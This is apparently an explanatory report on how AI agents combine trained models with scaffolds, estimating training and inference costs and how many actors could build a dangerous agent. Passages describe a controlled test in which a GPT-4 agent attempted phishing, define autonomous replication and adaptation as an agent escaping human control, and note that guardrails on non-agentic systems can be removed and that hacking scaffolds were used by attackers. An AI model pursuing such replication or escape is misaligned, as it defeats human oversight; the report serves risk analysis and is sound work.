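# Training a frontier model or scaffolding an existing one: how many actors could build a dangerous AI agent

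## Models, scaffolds and agents

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting and reacting without a human approving each one. The agents that people use in 2026 to write software or browse the web have two parts. One is a general-purpose AI model, which a developer has trained at great expense. The other is a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model instructions, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. Engineers also call the scaffold a harness or a wrapper.

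Few organisations can train a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached), but many more can write a scaffold. The number of actors that could build a dangerous agent depends on whether training or scaffolding is the obstacle, and on what "dangerous" means.

### The model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text to continue it. Developers create the function through deep learning rather than writing it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes how deep learning works. Data passes through layers of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a numerical strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. After billions or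 trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned, from English grammar to the usual cause of a given error message. The finished model is stored as a set of files of numbers, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage takes less computing but a great deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the Report's estimate.

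Running a model after training is called inference. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes the process in an account of the company's programming agent, Codex. Software converts the incoming text, or prompt, into tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text), the model produces more tokens one at a time, and software converts those back into text. Inference doesn't change the model's weights. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can use only its weights and the text it is given, and its context window limits the length of that text. One call costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, though models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer cost more to run.

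Some developers publish their models' weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone on the internet can download its parameters; they can then use and modify it without restriction. Other developers keep the weights private, so outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's service, often by sending text from their own programs through an application programming interface (API).

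### The scaffold

A language model by itself answers once and stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) calls such a system a generator and reserves "agent" for one that runs in a loop. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more directly it acts in the world, the longer it does so, and the less human direction it has. They do not count existing foundation models as agents, but they say scaffolding can make a model more agentic. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts the same idea as an equation, agent = model + harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model.

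Scaffolds differ a lot, but the same parts keep turning up:

- A loop, which calls the model again and again until the task ends.
- Prompts, the standing instructions that go in with every call. Codex's prompts describe which folders the agent may write to, for example, and when it has to ask the user for permission.
- Tools, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold has to recognise a request for a tool in that text and carry it out.
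- Memory. The scaffold keeps the history of the task, decides how much of it goes into the next prompt, and may store notes on disk for later sessions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) goes so far as to define the whole harness as a system for managing context.
- Helper models: further copies of the model, or different models, that take on part of the job with a fresh context.

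Many products add safety limits, logs and checks on whether the agent finished the task, but an agent can run without them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an agent that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its scaffold did little more than tell the model to write out its reasoning, run the commands it wrote, and drop the oldest actions from the prompt when space ran out.

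AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, calls scaffolding a "fuzzy term" but usually excludes anything that alters the model's internals. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, changes the model's weights, so it counts as training rather than scaffolding, even when it is quick and cheap.

### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent built like Codex to fix a small calendar program that fails one of its forty automatic tests.

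1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the programmer's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model's output is a request for a tool: run the tests.
3. The scaffold runs them and captures the result. Thirty-nine pass. In the fortieth, the program gave February 2028 twenty-eight days where the test expected twenty-nine.
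4. The scaffold appends the request and the result to the prompt and calls the model again. With the error message now in view, the model asks for the file that computes the length of a month.
5. The scaffold adds the text of the file to the prompt. The model writes a corrected line that allows for leap years and asks the scaffold to save it, then to run the tests once more.
6. Another test breaks, because the new line mishandles the year 1900. That message goes back into the prompt too, and the model revises its line.
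7. All forty tests pass. The model now produces a message to the programmer in place of a tool request, and the scaffold stops the loop.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so it processes the whole accumulated history each time. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and exhaust the context window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues, a process called compaction.

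### What comes from the weights and what from the scaffold

Removing each part in turn shows what it contributes. Without the scaffold, the programmer could paste the error message and the faulty function into a chat window, and the model might well return the same corrected line. But the programmer would then have to save it, run the tests and paste the next error back in. A scaffold without a model could keep running the forty tests but would never propose a fix. The rule for leap years, the interpretation of the error, the choice of which file to open and the code itself all come from the model's weights. The scaffold gives the model access to the file, returns the test results and keeps the process going. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work in about the same way, assigning reasoning to the model and execution, memory, communication and logging to the harness.

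In real agents, that line is less clear. Codex has a planning tool, but it only records the plan that the model writes. Early versions of its compaction had the model summarise the conversation, so the agent's memory also depended on the model's ability to summarise. Sources also differ on what ends the loop. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* assigns that decision to the harness, while in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) the loop ends when the model chooses to give an answer instead of acting. Both descriptions fit step 7, where the scaffold checks for a condition that only the model's output can satisfy.

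In a 2023 test, an agent's scaffold worked properly, but its model was not capable enough for the task. Kinniment and colleagues told a GPT-4 agent to obtain a volunteer's Harvard login through a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password, and they intercepted whatever it sent. The scaffold let the agent delegate research to a helper. The model's instructions to the helper left out that the target was at Harvard, and the helper studied a different person with the same name. Splitting a task among helpers also adds work in coordination and communication, as *Beyond the Model* (2026) notes of software agents.

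A model also depends on its scaffold. A strong model will fail at an easy repair if the scaffold hides the error message or buries it under pages of stale output. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) explains that changing the scaffold can therefore improve an agent even when the model stays the same. AISafety.info regards the limits of such improvement as unknown, and adds that early hopes of rapid, almost trivial progress through scaffolding had not come true.

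The model and the scaffold can also be separated in practice. OpenAI publishes the Codex scaffold as open source, and it can call any service that implements the same interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that Codex therefore does not depend on any one language model. Codex ships with instructions written for particular models, so others may not work as well with it. Still, someone with a working scaffold can switch to a better model when one appears, without training one.

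### Two thresholds and a danger level

The training threshold is the money, computing power, data and skill an actor needs to train a model of a given capability. The scaffolding threshold is the access, money and skill an actor needs to build and run an agent on a model someone else trained. Even a brilliant programmer does not meet the scaffolding threshold without access to a capable model, whether by download, API or some other way.

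The danger level is the capability at which an agent could cause a specified serious harm. As a rough formula, let $C_h(m,s)$ be the capability of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ to bring about harm $h$, and let $D_h$ be the danger level for that harm. The agent is dangerous, with respect to $h$, when

$$C_h(m,s) \ge D_h.$$

Capability is not really a single number, but the formula shows that a developer cannot establish how capable its model is by testing one agent, because somebody else may write a better scaffold $s$. Kinniment and colleagues say this of their own tests, which measured the agents they had built and set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models. They recommend judging a model by the most powerful agents that people might make from it, allowing for later fine-tuning as well as later scaffolds. Getting a trained model to show the most it can do is called elicitation.

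"Dangerous" only has meaning in relation to a specific harm, and the level of capability that makes an AI agent dangerous differs greatly from one harm to another.

Breaking into a computer network resembles fixing a failing test. The agent tries something, the machine responds at once, and the agent tries again, so a loop and tools help directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software, and it states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. However, finding a flaw is only part of breaking in, and the danger level is far lower for a neglected office server than for a well-defended bank.

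A person can do the physical work of making a biological weapon. A model that only answers questions might therefore be enough, without a scaffold, if its answers get a novice past the steps that would otherwise have stopped them. Several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that kind of help. According to the Report, it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds such people back. Agents could make the work easier still, and Chan and colleagues worry about systems that plan and run experiments for groups without the expertise to do so.

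Kinniment and colleagues define an unusually concrete capability level for an agent that escapes human control, which they call autonomous replication and adaptation. The agent would have to make money, use it to obtain more computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, improve itself, and recognise and replace failed strategies. They did not require it to be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because it would have them anyway if they leaked or someone else stole them. Their 2023 agents completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, all chosen to be easier than actual autonomous replication and adaptation. The International AI Safety Report, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, still judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

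An agent can be capable enough to endanger a poorly defended network but still be far from able to survive on its own. Anyone counting the actors who could build a dangerous agent therefore needs to specify the harm.

### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a May 2023 essay, *AI Scientists*, in which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposed building AI systems that explain and predict without acting in the world. He acknowledged that guidelines for safe systems would not stop ill-intentioned or careless people from building unsafe ones, especially where an unsafe system brought an advantage in war or business. *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* argued that bad actors, especially states, could use an open-source version or develop their own. The reply treats these two routes together, although they differ greatly in cost.

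Turning a non-agentic AI, one designed to answer questions or estimate probabilities, into an agent can take little technical work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone could convert the non-agentic system it proposes by feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page thinks it can take even less, since a program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it grades highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that hostile actors might do this, and that regulations and treaties can reduce the risk but not remove it. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

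Views differ on whether the training threshold or the scaffolding threshold determines how many actors could build a dangerous agent. On the first view, scaffolding cannot make up for a model that is too weak for the task, and only a handful of organisations can train a strong one. Their choices therefore decide whether dangerous agents exist, and restraint among them matters a great deal. On the second view, a strong model has to be trained only once. Others can then download, rent or steal it, and they need only a loop and some tools to turn it into an agent, so a developer who declines to build agents removes only one of many actors who could. The disagreement is largely about whether a model strong enough to be dangerous is available to people who could never have trained it, which may differ from harm to harm and from year to year.

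## What training a frontier model takes, and how many can do it

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

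This record has stood for an oddly long time. The computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if this continued until 2030, the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's. Part of the explanation may be that developers put a lot of computation into experiments before they commit to a giant run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. Secrecy is probably another part, since there appears to be no public estimate of the training computation of any closed frontier model released in 2026.

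Even the older figures involve guesswork. When a developer doesn't disclose how much computation a model took to train, Epoch often infers it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose training computation was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### Chips, power and money

The price of a run follows from its FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other like this:

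$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price of a chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is the chip's maximum in FLOP/s, about $10^{15}$ for Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% and a rent of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. At 25% and 2 dollars, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about 22 million dollars. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4 costs about 1.1 billion dollars and uses 230,000 chips for 100 days.

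Developers spend less on the final training run than on the work that precedes it, which includes testing designs at smaller scale, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about 10% of that on the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent 141 million dollars on such computing in a year and Z.ai 216 million, with final runs taking about 23% and 12% respectively. A newcomer who already knew what works could skip much of the experimentation, but it is hard to say how much from three companies. Z.ai follows the leaders and still spends most of its budget on work other than final runs.

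Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of H100 chips:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
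| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, while its power supply rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough to run about 1.5 million American homes. Only part of this capacity is used for training, since roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving users.

A single data center can cost more than most companies are worth. Epoch AI estimates the cost of one of the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at 35 billion dollars. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud providers, so a new developer needs money and a provider willing to rent to it more than it needs the ability to build data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared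 with 433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers now plan deployments costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise by themselves.

### Data, practice tasks and people

Data has been less of an obstacle than some forecasters expected. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cited a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), considers the stock of public text unlikely to limit growth before 2030, partly because developers are likely to get better at training on model-generated text.

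Agents need a kind of training material that the web does not supply. To learn to finish long tasks, a model has to attempt them, and software has to check the results. A folder of faulty code with forty automatic tests could serve this purpose, like the calendar program in the earlier example. Engineers call such a set-up an environment and the training reinforcement learning, because it reinforces whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a developer can't get this ability just by copying a stronger model's outputs, and will probably have to build environments and pay for the trial and error. Reinforcement learning also uses chips poorly because the model spends so much of the time generating its attempts, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for it than for pre-training.

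Training a frontier model also takes skilled people. According to Epoch, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to estimates that Tadepalli (2026) collects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation needed to reach a given capability differs by up to 61 times between developers, which gives an idea of how much know-how matters. Grok 4's developer may have had the chips but not the best training methods. It used more pre-training data than anyone before, yet reviewers did not find the model markedly better than smaller rivals.

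### Counting the developers

Epoch's mid-2025 list of models trained with over $10^{25}$ FLOP, a threshold the EU's AI Act also uses, has 33 models from twelve developers. Seven are American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Aramco is the Saudi state oil company. Meta, Mistral and Nvidia have published the weights of models on the list. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also passed the threshold. It counts any developer that has passed it once, even if that developer no longer competes.

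DeepSeek isn't on the list, although its R1 model, trained with an estimated $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, came close to OpenAI's best models on some benchmarks in early 2025. Counting developers by training computation can therefore leave out an important one.

At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same list includes only xAI, for Grok 3, and possibly Anthropic, because Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The list surely understates how many actors could now train a model with that much compute. Even the smallest of the five fleets in the table, running at a quarter of peak speed, would perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about eight days.

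Epoch projects that, in its median scenario, 10 models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch first estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year from growth in investment (about threefold a year), chip performance per dollar (1.3-fold) and run length (about 1.13-fold). Together these imply growth of about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 4.6-fold. Epoch then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that of the largest roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, and samples as many models from this distribution as the trend in notable releases implies.

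Investment and the length of training runs are both uncertain. Epoch AI finds that training time has been growing by about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027, after which they would need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

The projection counts models, and one developer may release several. Epoch leaves counting developers to later work. A more relevant input to the projection is the number of models each year that come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The historical median is three. In the median scenario for 2030, more than 200 models have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, but only 11 are within a factor of ten of the largest run.

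A capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, is a better threshold than FLOP because it measures what a model can do. On Epoch's index of cyber capability in October 2026, closed models lead, and the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is some months behind. In computing, Epoch tracks the five developers in the table as the leading group, all of which belong to American companies. The group behind them is largely Chinese and includes Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most of these have published weights, though Alibaba has lately moved towards closed releases, as has Meta, once the best-known publisher of weights. In late 2026, then, five developers are at the frontier and perhaps a dozen are within reach of it.

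More actors could become frontier developers if they chose to. By Epoch AI's estimate, most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own huge fleets of AI chips and rent much of them out. A government that commandeered such a fleet would have the chips, though not necessarily the knowledge to train a frontier model. Geography also limits the number of actors. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training computation of frontier models.

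### The moving frontier and the fixed capability

The "cost of training a frontier model" can mean the cost of matching the current leader, which rises every year, or the cost of reaching a fixed level, such as GPT-4's, which falls as chips improve and developers find ways to do the same with less computation. For example, Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

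The fixed level matters more for dangerous agents, because an agent that could break into a hospital's network this year would still be dangerous after a better model appears, although the hospital may improve its defences.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous capability costs 500 million dollars to train today and that the cost falls fivefold a year. After $t$ years it costs

$$\frac{500}{5^t} \text{ million dollars},$$

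which is 100 million after one year, 20 million after two and 800,000 after four. If spending on the largest run meanwhile triples each year, the frontier run that cost 500 million costs 4.5 billion after two years.

Twenty million dollars rents about 4,200 H100s for 100 days at 2 dollars an hour each. MiniMax and Z.ai could pay for several such runs a year out of the budgets they disclosed, and so could thousands of large companies, most governments and some very rich individuals. A big criminal group might have the money, but it would also need people who can run a cluster of that size. The 20 million covers only the final run. An actor that had to develop its own training recipe would spend roughly 90 to 200 million in all, if the final run took the same 10–23% of its budget as at the three companies above. At 800,000 dollars, the actors who could afford a final run start to include university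 groups and small firms.

### How fast the cost falls

The true rate of algorithmic progress is unknown, and fivefold a year is used for convenience. The most cited estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, used language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found faster progress, and a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), found much faster progress still. At the other extreme, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured gains appear only in large training runs. The last column below applies each rate to the illustrative 500 million dollars and ignores falling chip prices.

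| Estimate | Basis | Fall in computation per year | Cost after two years, million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gains independent of scale | Retrained older designs, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 420 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 69 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | Benchmark scores and training computation | 6-fold | 14 |
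| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | As above | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 6 |
| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 0.14 |

Depending on how fast training gets cheaper, after two years the same capability is within reach of either a few giant companies or a well-paid engineer with savings. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that at the fastest rate, small clusters that no government monitors would be enough, and eventually perhaps a single consumer chip.

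Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A line through every model measures typical progress, while a steeper line through only the most efficient ones measures what the best-informed developers can do. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, whereas MIRI's figure includes post-training, in years when developers were learning to train models to reason. MIRI also measures catching up to existing models, and developers doing this can train on those models' outputs. Benchmarks overstate the progress of some of these developers, because a small model can be tuned to well-known tests without becoming as good in general. Epoch AI adds that better data may account for most of the gains, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

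The dependence on scale is a bigger problem for anyone counting small actors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 scale (on a logarithmic measure) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. Large runs benefit from both changes far more than small ones. For runs of about $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, a smaller gain than chips made over the same time.

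*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the contrast in two formulas. Let $C$ be capability, $T$ training computation and $A$ the quality of the algorithms. Researchers usually assume

$$C = A \cdot T,$$

so that better algorithms help every run in proportion. An extreme version of scale dependence would be

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

Here, once $A$ exceeds $T$, further improvement in the algorithms doesn't help a run of that size. If reality lies between the two formulas, the fall from 500 million to 20 million could be quick, and the further fall to 800,000 much slower. But the same paper also suggests, less reassuringly, that developers may have found tricks for large runs because they were doing large runs. Someone limited to small runs might find different tricks, as academic labs do to some extent.

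Not every developer gets the savings, either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the computation needed to reach modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period. Progress shared across the industry explains a factor of only 7.5, and methods particular to one developer or one model explain the rest.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues describe what falling costs do to the distribution of capabilities. An actor invests $i$ dollars in training. The state of hardware, $f_h$, turns dollars into computation, and the state of algorithms, $f_a$, turns computation into performance:

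$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As both improve, reaching a given $p$ takes less investment, which they call the access effect, and a given investment buys a higher $p$, which they call the performance effect.

In one hypothetical, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual all start out unable to train a model with some capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor gets there first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X. Dangerous capabilities would spread in the same order, so the biggest developers would encounter them first and everyone else would have time to prepare.

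The access effect has been easy to see since 2023. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several developers released their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have used a tenth of o1's training computation, although Epoch calls its figure for o1 a guess.

The performance effect is harder to judge. Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to pull further ahead by raising their investment faster than others. Leaders did pull ahead in spending, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet by April 2026 the best Chinese models had not fallen far behind the best American ones on Epoch's general index. Epoch tentatively attributes this to the overall gap in computing, which had not widened much either. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also helped followers. *Keeping up with the GPTs*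 guesses that it cuts the computation a follower needs several-fold, which is less than the tenfold cut the follower would need. Distilled models can also be weaker than the original. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 80%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 73%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 29%.

The simple version of the model assumes that every actor gets each efficiency improvement immediately. Pilz and colleagues doubted this in 2023, noting that OpenAI had published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4. Small actors can't easily rediscover what leaders keep secret because, according to a review published by Epoch AI, the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that secrecy could slow followers substantially, but that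 they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

For some harms, the training threshold may already be low. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Renting that much computation costs about 200 dollars at the rates above. That figure doesn't cover the data or the expertise, and AlphaFold is not an agent.

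The simple version also leaves out anyone who downloads, rents or steals a model instead of training one, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper.

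## What building an agent on an existing model takes

Someone who builds an agent on a model that another organisation trained needs five things:

1. a model they can use, through a provider's API or from downloaded weights
2. a scaffold
3. money to run the model
4. the skill to specify the task and supervise the agent
5. accounts and servers through which the agent can act

Providers of closed models set rules that determine who meets the first requirement. Open-weight models come with far fewer rules. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone run and modify the model. According to Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, the licence's extra conditions apply only to large businesses.

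The fifth requirement is usually cheap. The agent that repaired the calendar program needed one folder on the programmer's computer. An agent that attacks a company's network needs a server to work from and perhaps some email accounts. An ordinary server without AI chips rents for a few dollars a month. The operator can also give the agent things they already have, such as a bank card and a phone number for identity checks.

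### The code

The core of a scaffold is a few lines long. In simplified Python:

```python
history = [instructions, task]
while True:
    reply = model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    command = extract_command(reply)
    if command is None:
        break
    history.append(run(command))
```

This is the same loop that repaired the calendar program. A usable version also has to handle commands that never finish and replies with garbled commands, and it should stop when it has spent too much.

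A published agent called mini-SWE-agent isn't much longer. It comes from the researchers behind SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page gives the length as about 100 lines for the agent itself, plus "a bit more" for the parts that contact the model, run the commands and start the program. The count leaves out the libraries the program loads, which are also free. The agent's only tool is the command line, which is enough to read files, edit them and run tests.

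With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this small program solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. It is now SWE-bench's default scaffold for comparing models on that set. It also works with open-weight models. GMI Cloud, which sells AI computing, reports that Kimi K3 reached 67.3% with it on DeepSWE, another software engineering test.

### From AutoGPT to Claude Code

Public scaffolds date from the weeks after GPT-4's release. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT, an open-source program that used GPT-4 to break a goal into tasks and work through them with web searches and files. It drew a great deal of attention but often got stuck repeating itself.

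A year later the SWE-bench researchers released SWE-agent, a more elaborate scaffold that solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench. At the time, developers trained models mostly for chat, so a scaffold had to compensate for much of what they lacked as agents. By July 2025 developers were training models to write software as agents, and the same group's 100-line program scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of problems. Still, results improved greatly while the code became much shorter, so most of the improvement probably came from the models.

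Commercial scaffolds, by contrast, have become enormous. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to VentureBeat (2026), version 2.1.88 of the public package included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. The code came to about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, roughly 5,000 times the length of mini-SWE-agent's core. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, noticed the file and posted a link, and within hours developers had copied the code to other sites. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks (copies under other people's accounts) before Anthropic had the code taken down.

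Anthropic called the leak a "release packaging issue caused by human error", according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). It was the second such accident, after a smaller one in February 2025. Neither exposed the weights of a Claude model.

How much the Claude Code leak lowered the scaffolding threshold depends on how closely a scaffold has to fit its model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who study how scaffolds affect performance, can't tell from their data how close that fit has to be. If Anthropic tailors Claude Code to its own models, and trains those models inside it, the code is less useful with other models. If the code works well with any model, a leak improves many models at once, including ones whose users Anthropic would never have served. The leak probably made little difference to who could build an agent at all, because OpenAI's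 Codex scaffold and mini-SWE-agent were already free. It may have made more difference to how good the agents of competitors and criminals could become. Gundlach and colleagues also expect the best scaffolds to become more expensive to develop, which would widen the gap between a scaffold that works and a leading one.

Some public scaffolds are built for hacking, so an attacker who can't write one can download one. ThreatBook, a security company, withdrew its open-source agent CyberStrikeAI from the code-sharing site GitHub in late November 2026, after attackers used it to automate break-ins. By then the program had over 1,300 forks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page, and independent copies remained online.

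### Paying by the token

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. They also discount cached input, which is text they have stored from an earlier call. The discount matters for agents because the scaffold resends the whole history at every step.

Suppose the first prompt is $a$ tokens long and every step adds $d$ tokens to the history. Over $n$ calls the model reads

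$$na + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in all, so for a long task the total grows with the square of the number of calls. Take a job of 200 calls that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, half of them written by the model. The model reads 21.9 million tokens over the whole job, although only 209,000 of them are new. It writes 100,000.

Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of a leading closed model. Franzen reported in November that Anthropic charges 20% less for it than for its predecessor (*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The cached price below comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison of providers, and the Kimi K3 prices come from Northflank, a hosting company.

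| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Output, per million tokens | $40.00 | $15.00 |
| The 200-call job without caching | $179 | $67 |
| The 200-call job with caching | $10 | $9 |

The last row leaves out Anthropic's separate charge for storing text in the cache. Models that reason at length before each action would also generate more than 500 tokens per step. Even if the true cost were five times higher, an ordinary programmer could afford it.

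The open-weight model saves little here, because almost all of what an agent reads is cached input, which Anthropic sells for less. Other comparisons show much larger savings. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) describes a congressional report that found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Many open-weight models are also cheaper than Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, costs $4.40 per million output tokens. But neither open-weight nor closed models are too expensive for someone who wants to run one agent on one modest job.

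### Why a free download doesn't fit on a laptop

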